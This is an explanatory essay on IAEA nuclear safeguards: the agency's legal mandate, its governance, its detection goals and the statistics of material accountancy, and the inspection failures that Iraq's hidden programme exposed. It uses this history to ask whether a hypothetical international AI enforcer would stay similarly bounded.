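# IAEA safeguards: why the nuclear inspectorate's mandate grew but stayed narrow, and whether an AI enforcer's would

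## What are IAEA safeguards, and who controls the agency?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Founded in 1957, it has 182 member states and is an autonomous part of the United Nations system. Its staff promote civilian uses of nuclear technology, from power stations to cancer treatment. They also use accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

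By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is a modest amount of fieldwork for a system of this reach, about sixteen verifications per state on average, though the spread is very uneven. Inspectors also took nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals. The agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

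### Why the system follows the material

A state that wants a bomb needs a design, engineers, conventional explosives and a core of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook that the US National Nuclear Security Administration commissioned, calls getting this material the most important and most difficult step. Today's weapons use two such materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

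Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about seven atoms in a thousand are uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight) that a uranium bomb requires. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium with a few per cent of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapon-grade uranium has about 90%, although the Hiroshima bomb used uranium of only about 80%. Plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The state must then separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive used fuel, a process called reprocessing.

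Both routes run through the ordinary nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of industrial steps from mine to waste. Miners dig uranium ore, and mills turn it into a concentrate. Conversion plants turn the concentrate into a gas, enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235, and fabrication plants make the product into fuel assemblies. The assemblies spend some years in a reactor and then cool in ponds. The operator then either stores the spent fuel until final disposal or sends it for reprocessing, which recovers plutonium that can go into fresh fuel. Of these steps, only enrichment and reprocessing can yield material that would explode, so specialists call those plants sensitive. An enrichment plant that supplies power stations, for example, can also produce uranium for a weapon.

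The need for technical knowledge is a much weaker barrier to building nuclear weapons than it once was. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, tested one in 2006. Inspectors can measure uranium, but they can't remove knowledge from people who already have it. Rosenthal and colleagues explicitly assume that controlling the production and use of nuclear materials lowers the risk that weapons will spread. This assumption is sensible, but relying on it means that inspectors see a weapons programme mainly where it involves those materials, and much less well elsewhere.

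### The Statute and the treaty bargain

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries the benefits of nuclear technology under international supervision. Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, its founding treaty, the agency is both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose.

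The agency's original safeguards power was narrow. Article III of the Statute lets it safeguard materials, equipment and services that it supplies or supervises. It may also safeguard a deal between states if the parties ask, and a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. A state that neither requests safeguards nor receives anything from the agency has no obligations to inspectors under these provisions. The same article commits the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and any agreements those states sign.

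Article XX of the IAEA Statute defines what counts as nuclear material. It classes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special fissionable material", and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium as "source material". The agency's Board of Governors may add to either list, so physics only partly determines what the legal definition covers. Rosenthal and colleagues note that neptunium and americium could be used in a nuclear explosive, but the Statute lists neither, and the treaty-based safeguards system does not cover them.

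The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, turned safeguards from a service on request into a general duty. Under the treaty, five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but must work towards disarmament. All other parties give up such weapons and in return receive a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article III, these non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they do not divert nuclear energy to explosives. Many of them complain that the five have disarmed too slowly and shared too little technology, and the five dispute both charges. This dispute matters for safeguards because any new inspection power falls mostly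 on countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons.

The NPT alone does not give inspectors access to a state. That requires a separate agreement between the state and the IAEA. States choose whether to join the NPT, but a non-nuclear-weapon state that joins must make such an agreement, so UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* is only partly right to describe these agreements as voluntary. At the end of 2024, decades after the treaty began, three such states still had no agreement in force, and the IAEA could not draw any conclusions about them.

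Safeguards agreements come in three types. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the model INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and 182 states had one in force in 2024. An item-specific agreement, of the older INFCIRC/66 type, covers only listed facilities or material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, have agreements of this type. Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state lists facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access, and 137 of the 182 had done so by 2024.

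### One routine inspection

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement first declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. If it has a plant that makes reactor fuel, it also gives the agency the plant's design. Inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches the design, a step that NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-governmental organisation) lists as design information verification. The agency and the government then agree on a "facility attachment", which sets out the detailed arrangements for that site.

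On a routine visit, according to IAEA training slides, inspectors first examine the plant's accounting and operating records and compare them with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA. They then verify the inventory itself by counting, identifying and weighing items. They also hold radiation detectors to some items, because a container with the right label and weight could still hold the wrong uranium. This test leaves the item intact. For greater precision, inspectors take small samples, which IAEA laboratories use up during measurement.

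Inspectors cannot measure everything again at every visit, so they also use seals and cameras. They put a seal on a container whose contents they have verified, and if the seal is intact when they return, they can carry the earlier result forward. Cameras record activity between visits. The IAEA treats both as a complement to material accountancy, the book-keeping and measurement at the centre of the system. How soon inspectors must return depends on what the site holds. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) works to a detection goal of one month.

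At a reactor, inspectors count the spent fuel elements under water with special cameras and compare them with the register, according to Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, a description from the Spanish nuclear industry's association. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of undeclared material can reveal undeclared work. The samples are sent anonymously to the agency's laboratory in Austria and to other specialised laboratories.

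Back in Vienna, analysts check whether the state's declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is accurate, and complete, meaning nothing is missing. Counting drums in a fuel plant tests correctness well but completeness poorly, because the inspector has to look for something that is on no list. The IAEA put little effort into looking for undeclared items until Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991.

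The agency publishes its conclusions once a year, and their wording depends on the rights each state has granted. For 2024 the IAEA concluded for 75 states, all with an Additional Protocol, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61 states with a Protocol and 31 without one, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. For India, Israel and Pakistan the conclusion covered the items under safeguards, and for the five nuclear-weapon states it covered material in "selected facilities". The agency can also decline to draw a conclusion, as it did in its report for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted this gap "with grave concern".

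### Who judges, and who can punish

Inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under a Director General, but the Board of Governors decides what their findings mean for a state. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly assembly in which every member state has one vote. Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars the staff from taking instructions from any government, but the Director General works under the authority and control of the Board, whose members are governments.

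The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board names the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state of any world region that those ten leave out. Countries with large nuclear industries therefore always have a vote on how inspectors should treat those industries. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by regional quotas. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority settles most questions, including whether a state has broken its agreement, while the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

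Under Article XII, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state is in non-compliance, it calls on the state to fix the breach and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These are a supplier's sanctions, which would hurt a country that depended on the IAEA for its reactor fuel but would have very little effect on one that has built its own enrichment plants.

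Any stronger response has to come from outside the agency. UN News lists diplomatic pressure, sanctions and further negotiation as possible results of a referral to the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons under the NPT, each hold a veto. The Council may act on an IAEA report but is not obliged to, and its record is mixed.

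Iran shows the limit of this division of labour. In June 2025 the Board ruled on Iran's failure to address serious safeguards concerns, as four Western governments recalled a year later in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026). Within days Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities since. On 19 November 2026 the same four governments went back to the Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Seventeen months after the strikes, the agency could request access and report Iran's refusal, but it could not force Iran to admit inspectors.

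The IAEA is thus an enforcer only in a limited sense, because it can detect and report violations but cannot punish them. It says safeguards aim to deter through early detection. A government that expects to be caught in time may not try. How well this works depends partly on the inspectors' skill and partly on how the government expects other states to respond to the report.

### What "bounded" means

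A bounded enforcer is a body with firm limits on its subject matter, access, resources and discretion. The IAEA has all four limits, and they work in different ways.

The agency's mandate covers nuclear material and the activities around it. If an inspector found a chemical weapon in a fuel plant, the weapon would fall outside that mandate.

Article XII of the Statute limits inspectors' access to what is relevant to the particular project or arrangement. This limit is easy to miss because it appears in the article's opening, while a later passage gives inspectors access at any hour to "all places and data" and to everyone whose work involves safeguarded items. The agency must also consult the state before assigning inspectors to it, and the state's officials may accompany them, provided that they cause no delay.

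The agency is short of money and staff by design. Article VII sets the principle that it should keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", and more than a third of the governments voting can block a budget.

Discretion is the freedom to decide what to pursue and what to do about it. Inspectors have some discretion, since they choose which drum to open and judge whether an explanation is credible, but they don't decide the verdict or the penalty. The Director General cannot withhold an inspector's report of non-compliance, because the Statute requires the Director General to send it to the Board.

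After 1991, states gave the IAEA's inspectors considerably more information and access, but the agency remained a nuclear inspectorate. That record is relevant to a hypothetical AI enforcer, an international body that would verify and enforce limits on the development or use of advanced AI. Such a body would differ from the IAEA in ways that affect each of the limits that kept the IAEA's mandate narrow. Enriched uranium is hard to make and can be weighed, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Governments must approve the salaries of the IAEA's human inspectors, but a largely automated enforcer could add inspectors by adding computers. It might also have the power to punish, which the IAEA lacks. Would similar limits keep an AI enforcer's mandate narrow, or did they work on the IAEA only because it was small, human and weak?

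## How much missing material must inspectors detect, and how soon?

A country with a large nuclear industry handles tonnes of nuclear material, and inspectors cannot account for every gram. The model comprehensive safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore sets them the smaller task of "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agreement gives no numbers for "timely" or "significant". The IAEA left those numbers to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation.

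In 1977 the panel proposed values for the amount of material, the time allowed, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. Cochran (2005) criticizes these values in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but notes that the panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepted them on those terms. Its inspectors still use the uranium quantities from its first glossary, published in 1980.

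### Eight kilograms, one month

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses when a state converts and machines the material. It is not a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

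The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The total weight of highly enriched uranium therefore depends on its enrichment, and is about 28 kg at 90% but 125 kg at 20%. For low-enriched uranium the significant quantity is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb. At the 4% enrichment typical of reactor fuel, nearly two tonnes of uranium contain that much uranium-235.

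The agency bases its deadlines on the conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It pessimistically assumes that the state already has every workshop it needs, has practised on substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimate therefore covers only the remaining chemistry and metalwork, not transport or final assembly. The table compares these estimates with the target times for detection, called timeliness goals, which Cochran quotes from the 2001 edition of the glossary.

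| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
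| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the detection goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the goal is longer than even the longest estimate, which Cochran finds puzzling. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, which supports the agency's figure of 7–10 days. A state that took metal the day after a monthly inspection could therefore finish its parts well before the next one.

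Cochran also complains that a month is far too short for diplomacy, and that agency staff could not even get a report through the Board to the Security Council in that time. Weekly inspections would answer his complaint about the monthly goal but not this one, because no inspection schedule can give diplomats more time than it takes to convert the material for a weapon. Only keeping such material out of a country would do that. Jones (2020) reaches roughly this conclusion in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, arguing that plants handling the material in bulk should not be in non-nuclear-weapon states at all. He points out that a government could also seize its declared material openly.

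Inspectors have to plan for a state that removes 8 kg of plutonium in one night and for one that removes 22 grams a day for a year. Visits during the year are meant to catch a sudden removal, and a full stocktaking, usually once a year, is meant to catch a slow one. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's Department of Safeguards, writes that in its yearly evaluation the IAEA gives more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness. Under the agency's standard criteria both goals apply facility by facility, so a state could take 3 kg of plutonium from each of three plants, more than a significant quantity in total, without reaching the limit at any of them.

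### Iran's stock in significant quantities

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That uranium contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235 (60% of the total), or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each.

News reports usually express uranium stockpiles as a number of bombs. The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes* gives 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as the amount needed for one weapon after further enrichment. That amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so a "bomb" in such reports is the same as one significant quantity. Iran also had 184 kg enriched up to 20%, which adds at most one and a half significant quantities, and about six tonnes enriched up to 5%, equal to roughly four significant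 quantities of low-enriched uranium.

On 30 July 2025 the agency wrote to remind Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and to say that verification was overdue. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which reports the letter, calls timeliness goals "performance targets". They bind the agency's planners, but a state does not break its agreement merely because a month passes without verification. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the agency's latest estimate dated from June 2025, and that the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

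### Why the books never quite balance

Where inspectors do have access, they compare what the plant's records imply should be there with what they and the operator can measure. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. Its books imply a closing stock of 300 kg. If staff measure 296 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg.

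At a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A bulk plant, which handles powders, liquids or gases, will almost never get zero, because every term in the formula has some measurement error and material sticks to the inside of pipes and equipment. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

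The expected error depends on the process. According to the IAEA's glossary, an enrichment plant should be able to close its material balance with an uncertainty of 0.2%, a plant making plutonium fuel with 0.5%, and a reprocessing plant with 1% for its plutonium. The figure is 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience. Instruments have improved since, but according to Jones, the agency's measurements were still often accurate to no better than about 1%.

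At a large plant, even a 1% error can amount to a lot of material. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with 1% uncertainty, the standard deviation of its annual balance, the usual measure of how widely results scatter, is 80 kg. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no missing material will show an apparent loss of more than 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations) about one year in twenty. Inspectors who set their alarm at 132 kg therefore accept a false-alarm rate of 5%.

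A real loss of 132 kg would set off that alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to catch a loss 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 3.29 in all. That is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Inspectors want to detect a loss of 8 kg, but a loss of that size would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. The annual balance is therefore close to useless for this purpose. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03%.

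Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was not yet running, and got 246 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes this as the amount that must go missing before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. That is slightly off, because 246 kg is the true loss that inspectors could count on noticing, and a smaller measured shortfall would already be hard to put down to chance. In the example above, the true loss was 263 kg and the measured shortfall was 132 kg. Under either description, 246 kg is far above 8 kg.

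### Monthly balances, seals and cameras

The obvious remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, and 3.29 times 6.7 kg is about 22 kg. Monthly balances would therefore reduce the detectable loss from 33 significant quantities to a little under three, provided the theft takes place within one month. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out the error in measuring the material still inside the equipment at the end of each month.

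More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month, an honest plant has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Inspectors could raise the threshold to avoid this, but they would then miss more real losses.

Monthly checks hinder a patient thief much less than the 22 kg figure suggests. If he takes 8 kg over a year, he removes two-thirds of a kilogram a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the twelve results, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. If each month's error is independent, high and low readings partly cancel out, and the detectable yearly loss falls to about 76 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors don't cancel out and the figure goes back to 263 kg.

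Seals, cameras and similar measures, which the agency calls containment and surveillance, also help. Plutonium powder in a sealed can adds no new measurement error to each balance, so the statistical problem is limited to material still moving through the plant. Cameras make theft harder, because a thief who can hide 8 kg in the measurement error must still carry it out of the building unseen.

It is hard to put a probability on that obstacle, and cameras cannot measure how much material is present. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes tampering with seals and cameras, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. Seals and cameras also depend on an unbroken record, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. The agency lost that record for Iran's enriched uranium in 2025, and Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock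 long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that re-establishing a full picture would be long and difficult.

### Three plants with plutonium missing

Lyman collected cases of real plants whose material accounts did not balance. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which started up in 1988, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the stuck powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or more than 10 kg if the gloveboxes held all 69 kg. Even if they did, the agency could not use these measurements to rule out that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere.

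The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted. The dispute continued until a Washington advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made it public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kg.

Japan admitted in 2003 that it had found 206 kg less plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant than the plant should have received since 1977. A few months later it explained most of the gap, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had gone into discarded fuel cladding, and 29 kg had decayed into another element. That left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

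In 2005 a broken pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed the problem before the plant's safety staff did, which counts in favor of material accountancy, but it took them eight months from the start of the leak. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, shared the IAEA's goal of detecting one significant quantity of missing material within a month. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had said that the plant's near-real-time accounting system was fully operational. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not designed for that kind of tracking.

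Lyman does not allege that anyone diverted plutonium in any of these cases, but they show that his complaint is about more than statistics. At the Tokai fuel plant, the agency knew that the discrepancy was several times the significant quantity, and it still took years to get an answer.

### Are the quantities too large?

Critics also argue that 8 kg is too high. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, proposed cutting the values by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

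Their own estimates support a cut, but whether it should be eightfold depends on a state's technical skill and the yield it wants. They calculate that a highly capable state could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. A state with low technical skill that wanted 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium. These amounts cover only the weapon itself, whereas the IAEA's figures also allow for losses during manufacture. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium therefore looks about right for a low-skill state's first 20-kiloton bomb, but it is far too high for a skilled state that would settle for one kiloton.

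Moore also cites a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, which argues that the present system may regulate some materials too lightly and impose disproportionately tight accounting on others. The values change abruptly at 20% enrichment, for example. Just below that level, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 and the deadline is a year. At 20%, they become 25 kg and a month. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Material that counts as one significant quantity under the low-enriched standard would thus count as three under the highly enriched one.

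Defenders of the values reply that a significant quantity is a planning figure. Moore stresses that it is neither the minimum needed for a bomb nor the amount in a typical one, although people often describe it in both ways. This answers the charge that the agency has its physics wrong, but not the charge that it inspects too little, because a planning figure that is too high leads the agency to plan too little inspection. Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection.

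Cost is the main obstacle to lowering the value. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The formula above supports this for a bulk plant, because with the same instruments, halving the detectable loss requires halving the amount of material that passes through between balances.

The increase would be smaller in a store of separate items. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four, and inspectors must check 44 to have a 90% chance of opening at least one of the empty cans. If the target drops to 4 kg, the thief needs to empty only two cans and the inspectors must check 69, which is 57% more work. Doubling is therefore a fair rough estimate for the most difficult plants but probably too high for simple stores.

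### A technical number with a political choice inside

A fixed number restrains the agency, because inspectors can't treat every missing gram as a scandal or invent a stricter threshold for a government they distrust. The number also protects inspectors, because they can insist on monthly checks in a friendly country without accusing it of anything. A limit on the computing power used to train AI systems could restrain and protect an AI enforcer in the same way.

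But the number depends on choices that physics does not settle, such as how to weigh false alarms against missed thefts. Lyman argues that the 5% false-alarm rate is too low, and that people who accept strict airport screening would accept more false alarms here too. The comparison is weak, because a false alarm at an airport delays a traveller by a few minutes, while one at a plutonium plant can lead to a shutdown and an international dispute. But he is right that 5% is a choice, and that it favours plant operators and their governments over people who fear a hidden bomb.

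Money is another obstacle. Moore calls any change to the values "politically charged" because the agency is chronically short of funds. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than even the present goals require. The NPPP (2014), a University of Texas research project on nuclear proliferation, found that experts had discussed technical improvements to safeguards for decades, but that the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections, governments' concern for their sovereignty, and cost had prevented those improvements.

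The agency used to have an "accountancy verification goal" alongside the 8 kg goal, based on the loss that measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. At a plant like Rokkasho, that would have been about 246 kg. Lyman reports that the term did not appear in the agency's revised criteria of 1991 or its 2001 glossary. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but he suspects it concealed an embarrassing weakness. The older practice was better, because governments deciding whether to allow a large plutonium plant need to know how much could disappear from it unnoticed, and they can't learn this from the 8 kg goal.

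## How did Iraq hide its programme, and what changed first?

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). In buildings the inspectors never entered, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium, separating plutonium and developing the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction. The agency learned of this only after the war, when the UN Security Council gave it special powers in Iraq.

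### A large effort that had produced very little

Iraq's main route to a bomb was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. A machine fires electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. The method is expensive and labour-intensive, but it suited Iraq. The physics was in the open literature, no export-control list covered the main equipment, and Iraqi factories could build the prototypes, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997).

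Four experimental machines in building 80 at Tuwaitha began producing enriched uranium in the spring of 1988. Iraq also built a production plant for 90 machines at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. A twin plant at Ash Sharqat, 200 km north-west of Baghdad, might survive if an enemy found and bombed Al Tarmiya.

A rival group at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, worked on centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. German experts helped, but in 1991 the group was still a few years from a working plant. Other teams worked on the weapon itself. Papers that inspectors seized in Baghdad in September 1991 described calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core, and early work on its firing system. Iraq insisted that its Al Atheer site was only a materials centre, but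 admitted on 21 October 1991 that the site also served the weapons programme, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest from the Federation of American Scientists.

Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment, but by Albright's count its electromagnetic machines made only about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium. Inspectors looking for missing kilograms therefore had almost nothing to find, although the programme was already very large. Albright estimates that without the war Iraq would have had enough highly enriched uranium for a first weapon by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

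Iraq did misuse one of the reactors that inspectors visited. Its scientists secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in the reactor and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it, in breach of the safeguards agreement. They had also extracted 2.26 grams from a spent fuel element that the agency had exempted from safeguards. The two amounts together are less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

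Iraq's plan of August 1990, made after it invaded Kuwait, was much more dangerous. The leadership ordered engineers to take the highly enriched uranium out of the safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. Albright lists 39.5 kg of this uranium at an average enrichment of about 84%, which is about 33 kg of uranium-235, or one and a third significant quantities. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, before the engineers had extracted any. Safeguards existed to catch this kind of diversion of declared material, but inspectors visited twice a year. That left about six months between visits, as long as Iraq had allowed to extract the uranium and build the bomb.

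### Gaps in the text and habits of the inspectors

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes two causes of the agency's failure. The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, kept some things out of the inspectors' reach, and inspectors also had powers they hardly used.

The agreement gave inspectors on routine visits access only to "strategic points", the places in a declared plant that the agency and the state had agreed were enough for checking the material. An inspector at a Tuwaitha reactor had no routine right to enter the building next door.

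The agreement also exempted the first steps of the fuel cycle from full accounting, which begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim without having to report it, and then fed it into a secret conversion plant. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq properly declared its uranium purchases from Niger and Portugal, but Thorne names both countries among the sources of nearly 400 tonnes of imported uranium that Iraq had never reported.

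Another gap was that states had to report transfers of nuclear material, but not of the machines that process it. Foreign companies sold Iraq centrifuge parts and special power supplies, and their governments had no duty to tell the agency. Iraq also did not have to declare factories that made magnets or centrifuge rotors, because they held no nuclear material.

INFCIRC/153 leaves the deadline for submitting a new plant's design to a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. The standard wording, Code 3.1, required states to submit the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore legally build most of an enrichment plant in secret before it had to report it. Ash Sharqat was 80–90% complete at the time of the bombing, and Iraq was not yet under any firm obligation to report it.

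Habit caused the rest of the failure. Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 lets the agency ask for a special inspection, with access to further information and places, when the information it has is "not adequate" for its responsibilities. Officials came to see special inspections as hostile acts, and by early 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the request of Romania's new government. Inspectors rarely went back to check whether a plant still matched its declared design, and nobody in Vienna systematically read scientific journals or the press for signs of secret work.

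Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the agency tacitly relied on national intelligence services to bring it evidence of any secret plant. The services did not do so in Iraq's case, although at least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war and several were intercepting Iraq's purchases for centrifuges. Even a tip about Al Tarmiya might not have been enough, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

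Better inspection habits would probably have helped most at Tuwaitha. The agency's lawyers later concluded that inspectors could legally have taken dust samples there, close to the hidden work. At the distant sites, the lack of information mattered more. Al Tarmiya was already enriching uranium before the war, so Iraq broke its agreement by not reporting the plant. But neither the foreign companies that sold Iraq power supplies for the plant nor their governments had to give the agency any report that could have exposed the omission.

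### What the Board changed first

Hans Blix, the Director General, began with measures that needed no new treaty. In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections, including access to additional locations, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this could mean the Board expected few violations, or that it wanted inspectors to use the power only as a last resort, which would have preserved the old habit.

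The Board also moved the deadline for design information. Under the revised Code 3.1, a state is to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and to send more detail as the design develops. India complained that early designs were trivial and expensive to collect. Germany doubted that anyone could tell so early which details mattered. The Board approved the change anyway, but could only call on states to accept it, because each state's Subsidiary Arrangements had to be changed separately.

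Using outside intelligence was more contentious. Blix wanted to use information that governments collected "through national means" and to set up a small unit to assess it. The Board left this out of its February 1992 decision, and Germany and Belgium objected. The Board settled the matter in practice a year later, when it accepted American satellite images as part of the case for a special inspection in North Korea.

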